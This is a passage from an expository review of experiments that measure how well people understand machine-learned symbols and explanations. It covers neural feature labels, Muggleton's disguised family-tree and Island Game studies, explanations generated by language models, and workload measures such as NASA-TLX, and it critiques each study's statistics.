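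The readers in this test were Paulo and Belrose themselves. On a smaller set of 40 features, the scores of two human readers correlated at 0.87, so the results don't seem to depend on one person's judgement. But Paulo and Belrose are specialists who study such features every day, and other people might find fewer of the patterns.

Once a feature has a label, the reader's task is to match the label to examples. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) says the most common test is probably to show people the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and ask whether the label fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues argue there that this test is too easy to pass. Suppose a neuron responds to all dogs but most strongly to poodles. The label "poodle" fits the strongest examples but is too narrow. If another neuron responds only to poodles, the label "animal" also fits its strongest examples but is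 too broad, because most animals don't activate the neuron.

Oikarinen and colleagues took images from the whole range of a neuron's activity. Workers saw a label and 15 images at a time and selected the images that showed the concept. The label's score is the correlation between their selections and the neuron's activity. For 200 neurons in two vision models, the best of five labelling methods averaged only 0.19. The methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones, perhaps because they describe the images that most activate the neuron in too much detail.

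A correlation of 0.19 doesn't mean that the workers failed to recognise the concepts. They never saw the neuron's activity, so they could recognise every poodle and the score would still be low if "poodle" was the wrong label. For compilation, the more relevant figure is their 13 percent error rate. The correlation mostly reflects whether the label is true of the neuron. (The workers' answers weren't the only ingredient, either. In one version of the score, an image-recognition model's opinion counted as well, and this raised the averages. The same labelling method came first in both versions.)

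*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a stricter matching test for text. Three annotators each judged 50 features. For each feature, they saw its label and two passages with similar meanings, and had to pick the one that activated it. Because the passages were similar, a vague idea of the topic wasn't enough to choose correctly. An annotator who guessed every time would still get about 25 of the 50 right.

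People can find a good label and still have trouble applying it. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), 16 participants described two image features in their own words and then predicted how strongly new images would activate each one. Most correctly identified "branches" and "water", but the average correlation between their predictions and the real activations was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, and it varied widely between people, especially for water. Six of the 20 new images didn't activate the feature at all. The seven participants who identified all or nearly all of these had written more detailed descriptions. Two features are far too few for a general conclusion, but the result shows why a tester should also check whether readers can apply the label they find.

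### How recognition tests go wrong

A suggestive name can lead readers to skip the rules. Suppose the grandparent rules are missing one of their four lines, but the relation is labelled "grandparent" instead of p. A reader who trusts the label will accept pairs that the rules exclude, and she still gets full marks if no question includes those pairs. Meaningless labels prevent this, but the test then no longer uses the symbols that real users will see. It is safer to test both versions, as Muggleton and colleagues did with the names inside the rules.

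Pictures can also suggest concepts they don't contain. Someone who sees a kitchen may mark "stove" without looking for one. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured recognition as the share of present concepts that people found. This measure has no penalty for wrong guesses, so a participant who marked every concept on the list would have scored 100 percent. Testers should also report false alarms, the concepts people marked that were not in the picture.

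Often more than one answer is acceptable. One student in Osnabrück who had seen only meaningless labels wrote that X and Y "are connected via an internode". That is a fair description of the rules, and arguably a better one than "grandparent", since nothing in q1 and q2 has to do with families. In a later experiment, Muggleton and colleagues presented the same structure as a chemistry problem. If the tester accepts only the family term, a reader can lose marks for describing the rules without guessing that they concern families.

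The accepted answer for a network feature may depend on the examples used to find it. When Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 neurons using two collections of images, 60 of the neurons received very different labels. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. A reader who studies images from the first collection but is marked against a label from the second will seem to have failed.

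*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) describes a test in which volunteers looked for features with the same meaning as a given one, without knowing which method had proposed each candidate. They could mark any number of candidates as "valid" and one as "best", or skip the question if nothing matched. This separates acceptable matches from the best one and doesn't force people to choose a match when they see none.

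Free-text answers also require someone to decide which wordings count as correct. For the grandparent relation, students in Osnabrück wrote "parent of parent", "child of child" and "grandchildren". The last two describe the relation from the other end. A student who wrote "grandchildren" may have correctly meant that Y is a grandchild of X, or she may have confused the direction. Her other answers can help to show which. Bill is Bob's grandfather in the family tree, so if she accepted p(bill,bob) and rejected p(bob,bill), she had the direction right. But if testers use those answers to mark the names, they can't treat a link between correct names and high scores as evidence that recognition helps, because the scores helped determine which names were marked correct.

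## Testing whether readers can use the symbols on new cases

In this kind of test, a reader studies the symbols and then classifies new cases. She may be able to use a relation even if she can't name it, and nobody has to decide which names are correct. But it is hard to tell how much the symbols contributed to her score. If she also saw examples, she may have worked out the relation from those and hardly looked at the symbols.

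Testers compare two similar groups of readers. One group studies only examples, while the other also gets the symbols. Both then answer the same kind of questions about new cases. If the readers with the symbols do better, the symbols probably helped. Muggleton and colleagues' version of Michie's ultra-strong criterion also requires this comparison.

### A family tree disguised as chemistry

Muggleton and colleagues needed a relation that students would find hard to guess from examples. They took the family tree from their experiment on naming, replaced the people and relations with meaningless labels, and presented the result as an invented branch of chemistry. The relation to learn was "exothermic", which had the same structure as "grandparent". Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples, produced four rules for it.

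In December 2016, 43 cognitive science undergraduates in Osnabrück took part during a lecture. They knew Prolog and logic but had never studied how programs learn logical rules. The researchers divided them at random:

- 22 students saw the examples and had to describe the rule, in Prolog or in plain language. They then took a test of seven questions, saw Metagol's rules and took a second test of the same form.
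- 21 students did an unrelated task first, so that they spent similar time and effort. They then saw the rules and took the test once.

Only one of the 22 students found the correct rule from the examples. Twelve wrote a wrong rule, which often missed some positive examples or covered some negative ones, and nine wrote nothing. The mean scores below exclude the student who found the rule.

| Group | Mean score before seeing the rules | Mean score after seeing the rules |
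| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples first, then rules (21 students) | 1.76 (standard deviation 2.07) | 5.24 (standard deviation 1.92) |
| Rules at once (21 students) | not tested | 4.33 (standard deviation 2.39) |

The rise from 1.76 to 5.24 is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but the rules may not account for all of it. By the second test, the students had spent time with the invented chemistry and answered seven similar questions, so they might have improved a little without the rules.

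Comparing 1.76 with 4.33 avoids this problem, because both scores come from students taking the test for the first time. Muggleton and colleagues don't report a significance test for this comparison, but their means and standard deviations give a difference of 2.57 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 4.0. The rules very probably raised scores, but with only 21 students in each group it is hard to say by how much.

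After seeing the rules, the students who had first struggled with the examples scored 0.91 points higher than the others. The difference could be due to practice with the questions, a better grasp of the domain, or chance (p = 0.119).

Leaving out the successful student slightly biases the comparison against the examples, because nobody could identify and remove similarly able students from the other group. But this makes little difference, since even with her full marks on both tests, including her would raise the mean only from 1.76 to 2.00.

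### Scoring worse than a coin

The score of 1.76 is strangely low. If the test had the same format as the one on family relations, a student who guessed every time would average three.

One likely reason is that students could decline to guess. In the experiment on family relations, they could answer "don't know", and the score was the number of correct answers. If the same applied in the chemistry experiment, a "don't know" scored zero, while a blind guess scored 0.43 points on average. Muggleton and colleagues don't state in their article how they scored "don't know" in the chemistry experiment, or how often students chose it. If students chose it for about 40 percent of the questions and guessed on the rest, they would average roughly 1.76.

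Wrong rules could also have pushed scores below three, because a student who confidently applies a wrong rule can get nearly all of the true-or-false questions wrong, while one who guesses gets half of them right.

The first explanation matters more for the size of the effect. Students who had seen only examples had good reason to answer "don't know", whereas students with the rules could at least try to trace them. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore come from willingness to answer. If the students without rules had guessed every time and averaged three points, the advantage of the rules would have been 1.33 points instead of 2.57. The lower figure probably understates the advantage, because some students with the rules may also have answered "don't know" and would have gained from guessing. Testers can avoid the problem by making everyone answer, or by reporting the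 "don't know" answers separately.

Muggleton and colleagues conclude that some relational concepts are hard for people to learn from examples but easy to understand from an abstract explanation. The first claim depends heavily on the rule being disguised as chemistry. The students all knew what a grandparent is, and most would presumably have found the rule if the examples had been about fathers and mothers. As for the second claim, 4.33 out of seven is not a high score. Students in the earlier experiment averaged 5.9 on the grandparent problem, although many of them had familiar names to help them and all had already worked through two similar problems. It would be safer to say that the chemistry rule was easier to understand than to discover.

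### The explanatory effect

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned the comparison between the two groups into a measure. They define the *explanatory effect* of what a machine has learned as

```
E_ex = C_ex − C
```

C_ex is people's mean accuracy on new cases after studying an explanation based on what the machine learned, and C is their mean accuracy after studying the examples alone. In the chemistry experiment, C_ex was 62 percent and C was 25 percent, so the explanatory effect was 37 percentage points.

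The effect is negative if people do worse with the explanation. For example, if readers average 70 percent with examples alone and 60 percent with an explanation, the effect is −10 points. An explanation can hurt even though readers are free to ignore it, because they don't know in advance that it won't help, and reading it takes time and attention away from the examples. They may also remember only half of a rule and apply that half where their own judgement would have been better.

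As with the stricter versions of Michie's criterion, a rule that everyone understands perfectly has no explanatory effect if the examples alone would have taught them as much. Conversely, a middling score on the chemistry rules counts as a large effect because the examples were so hard to learn from. The explanatory effect therefore shows whether adding the symbols helped, but it can't replace the comprehensibility score.

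### A game in disguise

Ai and colleagues examined whether explanations could harm as well as help. They began with noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and tested undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They found no consistent effects. Most of the adults were already good at the game and had little room to improve, while the pupils seemed overwhelmed by the amount of information.

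They therefore disguised the game, much as Muggleton and colleagues had disguised the family tree. In the Island Game, two players take turns occupying nine territories on three islands. Each territory has one or more resources, and a player wins by controlling a whole island or three copies of the same resource. Every winning set corresponds to a line in noughts and crosses, but the territories don't have to form a line on the screen, so players are less likely to recognise the game.

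A learning program called MIPlain worked out how the first player can win. Its strategy relies on the idea of a *pair*, which means that a player holds two of the three places in a winning set and the third is still free. In plain language, it amounts to this:

- *To win in one move*, make the move that completes a winning set.
- *To win in two moves*, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
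- *To win in three moves*, make a move that gives you one pair. Once your opponent has blocked it, you must be able to make a move that wins in two.

Participants first chose the best move in 15 positions, five of each kind. In training, they chose between two moves in nine positions and learned which was right. One group also saw text and pictures that explained why the right move wins and the wrong one doesn't. Everyone then chose moves in 15 final positions without explanations. These were rotated or mirrored versions of the first 15, so they were new only in appearance, but this was true for both groups.

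Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the results of 58, with 29 in each group. They excluded anyone whose initial score was more than one standard deviation from the mean, to leave out people who were already too good to improve or were struggling with the interface. The results therefore apply to people who start with middling ability.

The explanations made no clear difference for positions that could be won in one move. For wins in two moves, the two groups started at a similar level, but the group with explanations did better after training (p = 0.028). For wins in three moves, the group with explanations got worse (p = 0.005).

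The evidence of harm is statistically stronger than the evidence of benefit. Testing three kinds of position gave the researchers three chances to find an effect, and a standard correction for this lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. Only the harmful effect is still significant at that level. However, the evidence of harm is less clear in another way. Ai and colleagues write that performance "reduced after receiving explanations", which could mean that the group did worse than it had before training. The explanatory effect is a comparison with the other group, and a drop from one test to the next could have other causes, such as fatigue.

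They also tested students in Bamberg, but only nine remained in the analysis, two without explanations and seven with them. These groups were too small to show whether the explanations helped.

### The cognitive window

To explain why help turned into harm, Ai and colleagues propose that a learned theory can help people only if it falls within a *cognitive window*, meaning that it is small enough to learn and that using it takes less mental work than managing without it.

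The first condition treats learning as a search. A person who is trying to grasp a set of rules has to pick it out from all the sets of rules that she could have built from the same ingredients, and the number of these grows very quickly. If there are m templates for a rule, p predicates to fill them with, and at most j conditions in each rule, then the number of possible programs with n rules is about

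```
m^n × p^((1+j)n)
```

In the Island Game, Ai and colleagues count four templates, two predicates and at most two conditions per rule, so each rule multiplies the number of possible programs by 4 × 2³ = 32. There are about a thousand possible programs with two rules, about a million with four, and about 34 billion with seven. They conjecture that every group of people has a limit on the size of the space it can search, and that a theory whose space exceeds this limit does harm because people learn only part of the theory.

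The second condition concerns the work of applying the rules. Ai and colleagues estimate this work by counting the symbols a person would have to keep in mind at each step. A board counts as 10 symbols, one for the label "board" and one for each of its nine squares. A query for a legal move from that board has 12: the word "move", the 10 for the board and a placeholder for the answer. Once the person has found a move, a second board replaces the placeholder, which brings the expression to 21. The result "true" counts as 1, so finding a single legal move takes 12 + 21 + 1 = 34 symbols in total.

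They compare the mental work the learned strategy takes with the work a basic strategy takes, where the player knows only how to move and what counts as a win. A player using the basic strategy has to imagine her move, her opponent's replies and her own next moves, and each imagined position adds another board to the total. Counting pairs lets her skip much of this. They conjecture that explaining the learned strategy won't help if it doesn't take less work than the basic one.

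| Positions | Small enough to learn? | Cheaper than the basic strategy? | Observed effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win in one move | yes | no | no clear effect |
| Win in two moves | yes | yes | beneficial |
| Win in three moves | no (seven rules) | yes | harmful |

The results fit the window well, but Ai and colleagues had some freedom in setting its edges. They estimated the size limit from participants' written descriptions of their strategies, which rarely covered more than two rules among the Mechanical Turk workers or four among the students. So the limit came from the same experiment it was supposed to explain. An independent test would estimate the limit for one group, predict which explanations will harm a similar group, and check the prediction.

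Written descriptions may also underestimate what people can learn. Like the readers who predicted an AI's decisions but couldn't state the rule, people may be able to use more than they can put into words. Nobody gave a high-quality description of how to win in three moves, with or without the explanations, yet people in both groups got some of these positions right.

Size alone also doesn't explain the harm. Seven rules are understandably hard to learn, but failing to learn them should leave people where they started. Harm requires something more, such as people dropping a workable habit in favour of a rule they only half remember. Ai and colleagues suggest that partial knowledge was the cause, but the experiment doesn't show which parts people had learned or whether those parts led to the wrong moves.

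The two conditions are still useful for designing explanations. The second is easy to overlook because a short, clear rule such as "make the move that completes a winning set" looks like a good explanation, but it can't improve anyone's play if it describes what players would do anyway.

### Teaching the parts first

If the number of rules overwhelms people, one remedy is to teach the rules in stages, because someone who has already learned a part can treat it as a single unit when she meets the whole. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with merge sort, a sorting method that starts with single items and keeps merging them into longer rows until only one row is left. Merging combines two ordered rows into one by repeatedly comparing the first remaining item in each and taking the smaller. A learning program needed five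 rules for sorting when it started from scratch, but only three when it had already learned to merge.

Participants had to arrange fruit by weight without seeing the weights, by comparing two fruits at a time on a balance. Half learned merging first and the other half learned sorting first. Within each half, some also got text and pictures explaining merging, but nobody got an explanation of sorting. The sorting score was a rank correlation between a participant's order and the correct one, so nearly correct answers earned partial credit. For example, putting six fruits in the order 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 would score 0.66.

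The analysis included 79 of the 124 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, those who scored close to the average on a short reasoning test. They were in three groups of 20 and one of 19. People who had learned merging first were significantly better at sorting (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting.

The cognitive window predicts that explaining merging won't help people merge, because the program for merging is already the most basic solution and offers no shortcut. The study found no benefit, but with groups of this size it could easily have missed a modest one, so the result only weakly supports the prediction.

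The effect of order has stronger statistical support, but the people who learned sorting first may have done worse because their practice was less recent. Everyone took the sorting test last, so this group worked on merging between practising sorting and taking the test, while the other group practised sorting immediately before it. An experiment in which both groups had an equally long gap between sorting practice and the test would settle this.

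Ai and colleagues also recorded which fruits people compared, and matched each sequence of comparisons to the sorting method it most resembled. If people had learned to build sorting out of merging, merge sort should have become more common, above all among those who had seen merging explained. The results were:

| Learned merging first | Merge sort in training | Merge sort in the test | Quick sort in training | Quick sort in the test |
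| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With explanations | 0% | 2.5% | 17.5% | 23.8% |
| Without explanations | 2.5% | 10% | 16.2% | 19.4% |

*Quick sort* picks one item, divides the others into lighter and heavier ones, then repeats this with each part. Merge sort became more common mainly in the group that had no explanations. Even there, 10 percent is 16 of 160 answers, which could come from two or three people. Ai and colleagues take the increases as a sign that people rediscovered methods that divide a problem into smaller ones. Quick sort also does this, but it doesn't use merging, so its increase is hard to attribute to the lesson on merging. Between a quarter and a third of the test answers in these two groups matched none of the methods.

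The experiment suggests that studies of comprehensibility should record what readers learned just before the test, because a lesson on merging can turn "merge" from a private symbol into a public one. The same description of merge sort then contains less that is new to the reader.

### Explanations written by language models

In all of these experiments, people had to turn the learned rules into readable explanations or show them as Prolog. Experts wrote templates for the game and the sorting task by hand, and would have to write new ones for every new subject. In 2025, Muggleton and colleagues, with Ai as first author, tested whether language models could do this work instead. The subtitle of their paper gives the answer: *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Yet Suffice for Teaching Humans Active Learning Strategy*. (An LLM is a large language model.)

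An *active learning* strategy is a way of choosing which question to ask next. The participants had to find a faulty component, called a gate, in an electrical circuit with a light bulb that should be on. They could test the circuit by supplying power at a chosen point. The bulb lit up if the fault was before that point and stayed off if the fault was after it. The best test divides the possible faults most evenly, because it rules out about half of them whatever the result.

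A learning program produced logical rules for this strategy. Two language models trained on program code described the rules in plain English, and a third model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, combined the descriptions into an explanation. Language models then rated the explanations, and human experts chose from the best-rated quarter. The experts rejected some highly rated explanations because they were wrong, so undetected errors probably don't explain the outcome.

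The researchers recruited 150 people on Prolific, another online platform for paid studies, and analysed 144 of them:

- 40 people learned from practice problems with visual feedback on their answers.
- 62 people also got the generated explanations.
- 42 people also got short explanations written by experts.

Both groups with explanations also saw extra highlights in the feedback. After the lessons, everyone chose the first test to carry out in 15 new problems: five about circuits, five about finding a clog in a system of water pipes, and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The pipe and list problems tested whether people could transfer the strategy to another subject.

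Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference in any of the three subjects (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for water pipes and 0.41 for lists). Muggleton and colleagues had registered these analyses in advance, so they couldn't pick the comparisons that looked best. The language models had rated the generated explanations higher than the hand-written templates from earlier studies, but the generated explanations didn't lead to significantly better learning.

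The result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. With 40 people in one group and 62 in the other, a study has a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, but it will often miss smaller ones. The scoring may also have made differences harder to see. A participant's score for each problem depended on how much information her test would provide on average:

```
H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1−p) log2(1−p)
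```

Here p is the share of possible faults that fall in the smaller of the two groups the test creates. With eight possible faults, a split of four and four scores 1, a split of two and six scores 0.81, and a split of one and seven scores 0.54. These scores accurately reflect the information gained, but someone who doesn't understand the strategy at all can score quite well. Counting how often people chose the best available test would more sharply separate those who understood the strategy from those who didn't.

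Muggleton and colleagues then looked for effects in smaller groups. Among the 56 people who did well at the start, those given expert explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on the circuit problems than those given none (p = 0.046 after correction). The generated explanations gave this group no advantage (p = 0.75). In the list problems, the expert explanations helped people who had started well and spent longer reading. In the water problems, they seemed to help people who had started well and read quickly, but only on the difficult items. That advantage over practice alone was not quite significant (p = 0.052).

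The researchers rightly call these analyses exploratory. It is hard to see why expert explanations would help slow readers with lists and fast readers with water pipes, and dividing a sample in many ways tends to produce patterns like this by chance. The researchers also identified people who "did well at the start" by their performance on the first trial, which seems to mean the first of the 15 problems. People had already seen the explanations by then, so the explanations could have affected who counted as a strong starter. The share of strong starters didn't differ significantly between the three groups, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

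If the difference between the two kinds of explanation is real, it may be because the generated one was more complex. The expert explained how to choose a test in three short sentences, which told people to compare the sizes of the two groups for each test and pick the test whose smaller group is largest. The generated explanation gave the same advice, but readers first had to learn four new private symbols, which were tools with names such as "Circuit Divider" and "Optimal Test Finder". They then had to follow a five-step procedure in which some steps had several parts. Muggleton and colleagues think this complexity outweighed the benefit, as the cognitive window would suggest.

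The experiment can't confirm this, because the texts differed in length, layout and vocabulary at once. Nobody read a short explanation by a language model or a long one by an expert. Both models that wrote the final explanations also date from early 2025, and they were told to be clear and concise but given no length limit. A natural next test would limit newer models to three sentences, the length the expert used, and compare their explanations with the expert's.

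## Measuring time, mental effort and felt understanding

Readers can score equally well with two explanations and still find one much harder to understand. The computer science students in London answered nearly every question about the family relations correctly, whether they saw familiar names or meaningless labels. Their scores can't show which version was easier, because capable readers can make up for awkward symbols by taking longer or concentrating harder. Doran and colleagues equate comprehensibility with ease, so testers who want to measure it have to record time and effort as well as answers.

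### Study time and answer time

Inspection time is the time a reader spends studying the symbols before starting to apply them. *Answer time* runs from the moment a new case appears until the reader answers. One can be short while the other is long. Suppose one reader spends two minutes working out that p means "grandparent" and then needs three seconds per question. Another looks at the rules for 20 seconds and then needs 13 seconds per question, because she traces them in her head each time. The second reader's total time is lower until the two tie at the tenth question, and after that the first reader's is lower.

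A tester therefore needs to time studying and answering separately. The Osnabrück experiment on naming relations measured only their combined time, from when a problem appeared until the student had answered all seven questions.

People can also answer faster by being less careful, which psychologists call the *speed-accuracy trade-off*. If one group gets 90 percent right in 20 seconds per question and another gets 80 percent right in 12, the first group may have had harder symbols or may have been more cautious. Testers can give everyone the same deadline and compare accuracy, or set no deadline and compare times once accuracy is about equal. A later section covers how to combine time and accuracy. The Osnabrück results showed no sign of the trade-off, since the slower students tended to score lower.

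Testers usually compare times only for correct answers, because a wrong guess after two seconds doesn't show that two seconds is enough to understand the symbols. But if readers of a difficult explanation get only the easy questions right, the remaining times will be short, and the explanation will look easier than it is. It therefore helps to report how many answers the comparison leaves out.

They also usually work with the logarithm of the time. Answer times can't fall below zero, but a few can be very long, if someone answers the phone, for example. Five answers that take 5, 6, 7, 8 and 60 seconds have an ordinary mean of 17.2 seconds, which is longer than four of the five. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 10 seconds. Logarithms also treat equal ratios as equal differences, so going from 10 to 12 seconds counts as much as going from 50 to 60. In Osnabrück, students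 who gave a wrong name for "grandfather" without the helper had log naming times 0.31 higher than those who gave the right one. If these were natural logarithms, they took about 36 percent longer.

### Load from the material and load from its presentation

Two readers who both take 15 seconds may not have worked equally hard. *Cognitive load theory*, from educational psychology, describes the demand a task places on a person's limited working memory. *Intrinsic load* comes from the material itself and depends on how many things the learner has to consider together and how much of the material she already knows. *Extraneous load* comes from how the material is presented. Many researchers add *germane load*, the effort that goes into the learning itself.

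To apply the grandparent rules, a reader has to keep track of three people and two links between them, which is intrinsic load. If the facts are on a different page from the rules, turning back and forth adds extraneous load. The helper relation p1 is harder to classify because it depends on what the reader is meant to learn. If that is the relation "grandparent", whether to use p1 is a matter of presentation. If it is the program itself, the lines and their links are part of the material, so the load from them is intrinsic.

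A designer can reduce extraneous load without changing what the reader learns. To reduce intrinsic load, she has to teach less, or teach some of the material beforehand, as Ai and colleagues tried to do with merging. What counts as extraneous also depends on the reader. The notes that helped students with Othello's speech were mostly extra reading for the experts.

Some questionnaires try to measure the kinds of load separately by asking learners how far they agree with statements about each. Agreeing that they had to keep many things in mind at once indicates intrinsic load, while agreeing that finding the important information was exhausting indicates extraneous load. *A Systematic Meta-analysis of the Reliability and Validity of Subjective Cognitive Load* (Krieglstein, Beege and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies of four such questionnaires and found their internal consistency satisfactory.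 People who agree with one item about a kind of load therefore tend to agree with the others about it, but this doesn't show that they can tell the kinds apart. A reader who is lost in a set of rules may well not know whether to blame the relation or the way someone wrote it down.

### Rating the effort

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA researchers developed in the 1980s, initially for aviation. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* defines workload as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance. This definition suits cases where people get equal scores but bear different burdens to reach them.

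After a task, people rate six factors by marking a 12-centimetre line for each, with opposite adjectives at its ends. The factors are mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The tester converts each mark into a number from 1 to 100. For performance, a low number means that it went well. People also go through all 15 possible pairs of factors and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they choose a factor, from zero to five, is its weight. The overall score is

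```
workload = sum of (rating × weight) / 15
```

For someone who has just applied a set of rules, the calculation might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Factor | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Effort | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Own performance | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Time pressure | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |

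The products add up to 900, so the workload is 60. Many researchers skip the 15 comparisons and average the six ratings, which here gives 46. The choice affects how sensitive the score is to a change in the symbols. If harder symbols raised the mental demand from 80 to 100 and changed nothing else, the weighted score would rise by 6.7 points and the plain average by 3.3.

In practice, the weights don't reliably help. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) reviewed 550 studies, 29 of which compared the weighted score with the plain average. The plain average was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, and Hart concluded that "you can take your pick". The pairwise comparisons used to set the weights also annoy people. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo,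 2025) found that the full questionnaire was slightly more of a burden than a shortened one because the procedure frustrated people, not because of the little extra time it took.

The ratings are fairly stable. When Hart and Staveland repeated a study after four weeks, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.83. In the same study, people gave ratings about seven points higher on a computer than on paper, so testers shouldn't compare scores from the two. The early evidence is otherwise limited. The main validation study had six participants, all men. According to a checklist in the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), the original 1986 document contains no reliability coefficient and no test of whether the six ratings measure separate things. The ratings overlap a good deal, with mental demand and effort correlating at 0.76 in the validation study. Hart thinks they overlap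 because all six measure some aspect of the same thing. Someone testing explanations may therefore learn little more from six ratings than from one or two, especially as physical demand hardly matters when someone is reading rules.

The Paas scale has a single item, on which people rate their mental effort from 1 (very, very low) to 9 (very, very high). *Using a 360° Virtual Reality or 2D Video to Learn History Taking*, a trial with medical students, cites reliability figures for it between 0.82 and 0.90, measured as Cronbach's alpha. Alpha measures how well several answers from the same person agree. It can't be calculated from one answer to one question, so the figures presumably come from people who rated several tasks. Part of the agreement may then be due to some people giving high ratings to everything.

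Both instruments share the general weaknesses of ratings. Hart warns that a rating of one task can depend on what the person did just before. *Failure affects subjective estimates of cognitive load through a negative carry-over effect* reports that failing an operation in a hip surgery simulator influenced how people rated their load. Someone who has just struggled with one set of rules may likewise rate the next set differently from someone who starts fresh, so a test of explanations should vary the order between readers.

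The wording of the rating question also matters. *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* distinguishes ratings of how difficult something was from ratings of how much effort the person put in. The two usually agree, but they can differ when a reader finds a set of rules very difficult and gives up after very little effort. The Paas scale asks only about effort, so used alone it would make those rules look easy.

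Perceived effort does not measure learning either. The meta-analysis *The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes* (2024) found that learners who feel they are working hard tend to be less confident that they have learned, and that lower confidence goes with lower results. Felt effort is linked to results only indirectly. *Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory on Plan Presentational Choices* recommends effort ratings as a supplement to accuracy and time. For example, if people perform better with one version of a plan but take longer, high effort ratings can confirm that the better result took more effort.

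### Secondary tasks and pupil size

A *secondary task* measures mental effort without asking readers for their opinion. While working with the symbols, the reader also does something simple, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds. If she reacts more slowly or misses tones, the symbols are presumably taking up more of her attention. The second task has to be hard enough that readers do worse at it when the symbols take more attention, but easy enough not to disrupt their reading. The tester also has to check that readers didn't neglect the symbols to concentrate on the tones. Adding a second task also makes the reading less natural.

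Pupils widen slightly during mental effort, and an eye tracker can record this several times a second. In principle, this can show which line of a rule is hard, whereas a rating covers the whole task. But pupils respond much more strongly to light, so a reader who moves from a dark picture to a white page of text will have smaller pupils even if the text is harder. Testers therefore need to keep screen brightness the same for every version of the symbols, which is easy with black-and-white rules and difficult with photographs.

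Researchers have no independent standard for checking bodily measures of mental effort, even though these may look more objective than ratings. Hart and Staveland point out that a task has no "actual" workload with which to compare a person's rating. Pupil measurements can't be checked against one either. *The Validity of Physiological Measures to Identify Differences in Intrinsic Cognitive Load* reports that many studies compared bodily measures with NASA-TLX ratings because researchers considered NASA-TLX the gold standard. Agreement between the two makes both more credible, but when they disagree, researchers can't be certain which is wrong. One way to test the measures is to give people tasks that clearly differ in difficulty, such as adding two numbers and adding six, and see which measure detects the difference.

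### Grouping details and removing them

In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) ran an experiment that tried to separate how symbols affect accuracy from how they affect the time and effort people need. They started with explanations in which a logic program lists every rule and fact behind its conclusion, and shortened these lists, which can be long, in two ways.

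In the example, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. It needs water if it grows in water or in mud. *Removal* omits details that make no difference, such as spiky leaves when every flower in question has them. *Clustering* merges details that lead to the same result, so "grows in water" and "grows in mud" become "grows in water or mud".

Saribatur and colleagues give an exact condition for when such a simplification is safe:

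```
m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F))
```

P is the set of rules, F is the set of facts about one case, AS stands for the solutions that follow from them, and m is the simplification. On the left, one solves the case and then simplifies the solution. On the right, one simplifies the rules and facts and then solves. The two results must match for every case in a set chosen beforehand, but the guarantee doesn't cover other cases. A reader who has learned the version without the spiky leaves will wrongly expect a scent from a flower with smooth leaves.

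The experiment used invented rules about flowers, mushrooms and cacti. Readers had to decide whether a flower had a scent, whether a mushroom was tolerant and whether a cactus grew slowly. For each kind of plant or mushroom, they saw two positive examples with explanations. They then classified six new cases, three positive and three negative, without any explanation, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Each reader saw only one of four types of explanation:

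| Explanation | Readers | Accuracy compared with the full explanation | Answer time compared with the full explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 19 | | |
| Details clustered | 19 | higher (p = 0.009) | no significant difference |
| Details removed | 15 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Clustered and removed | 44 | higher (p = 0.016) | shorter (p = 0.018) |

Across all four groups, the type of explanation significantly affected accuracy (p = 0.049) and answer time (p = 0.001), but not confidence (p = 0.19). Saribatur and colleagues conclude that clustering improves understanding and that removal reduces mental effort.

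The evidence for better accuracy is borderline. The overall result only just reaches significance, and the type of explanation accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in accuracy. Saribatur and colleagues mention no correction for multiple comparisons. Four groups allow six comparisons, so the simplest correction would lower the threshold for each from 0.05 to 0.0083. Neither accuracy result meets that threshold, but both meet the threshold of 0.0167 that applies if only the three comparisons with the full explanation are counted. The estimated benefit of clustering is large, about 0.9 standard deviations, but with 19 readers in each group it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.6.

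It is also unclear whether clustering helped by making explanations easier to follow, because a clustered explanation can contain more information and readers may have done better for that reason. Someone who reads that a flower needs water because it grows "in water or mud" learns that mud counts. Someone who reads the full explanation for a flower growing in water doesn't learn this unless the other example grows in mud, so she has to guess when the test includes a flower in mud. A fairer comparison would list both habitats for everyone and change only whether they appear together.

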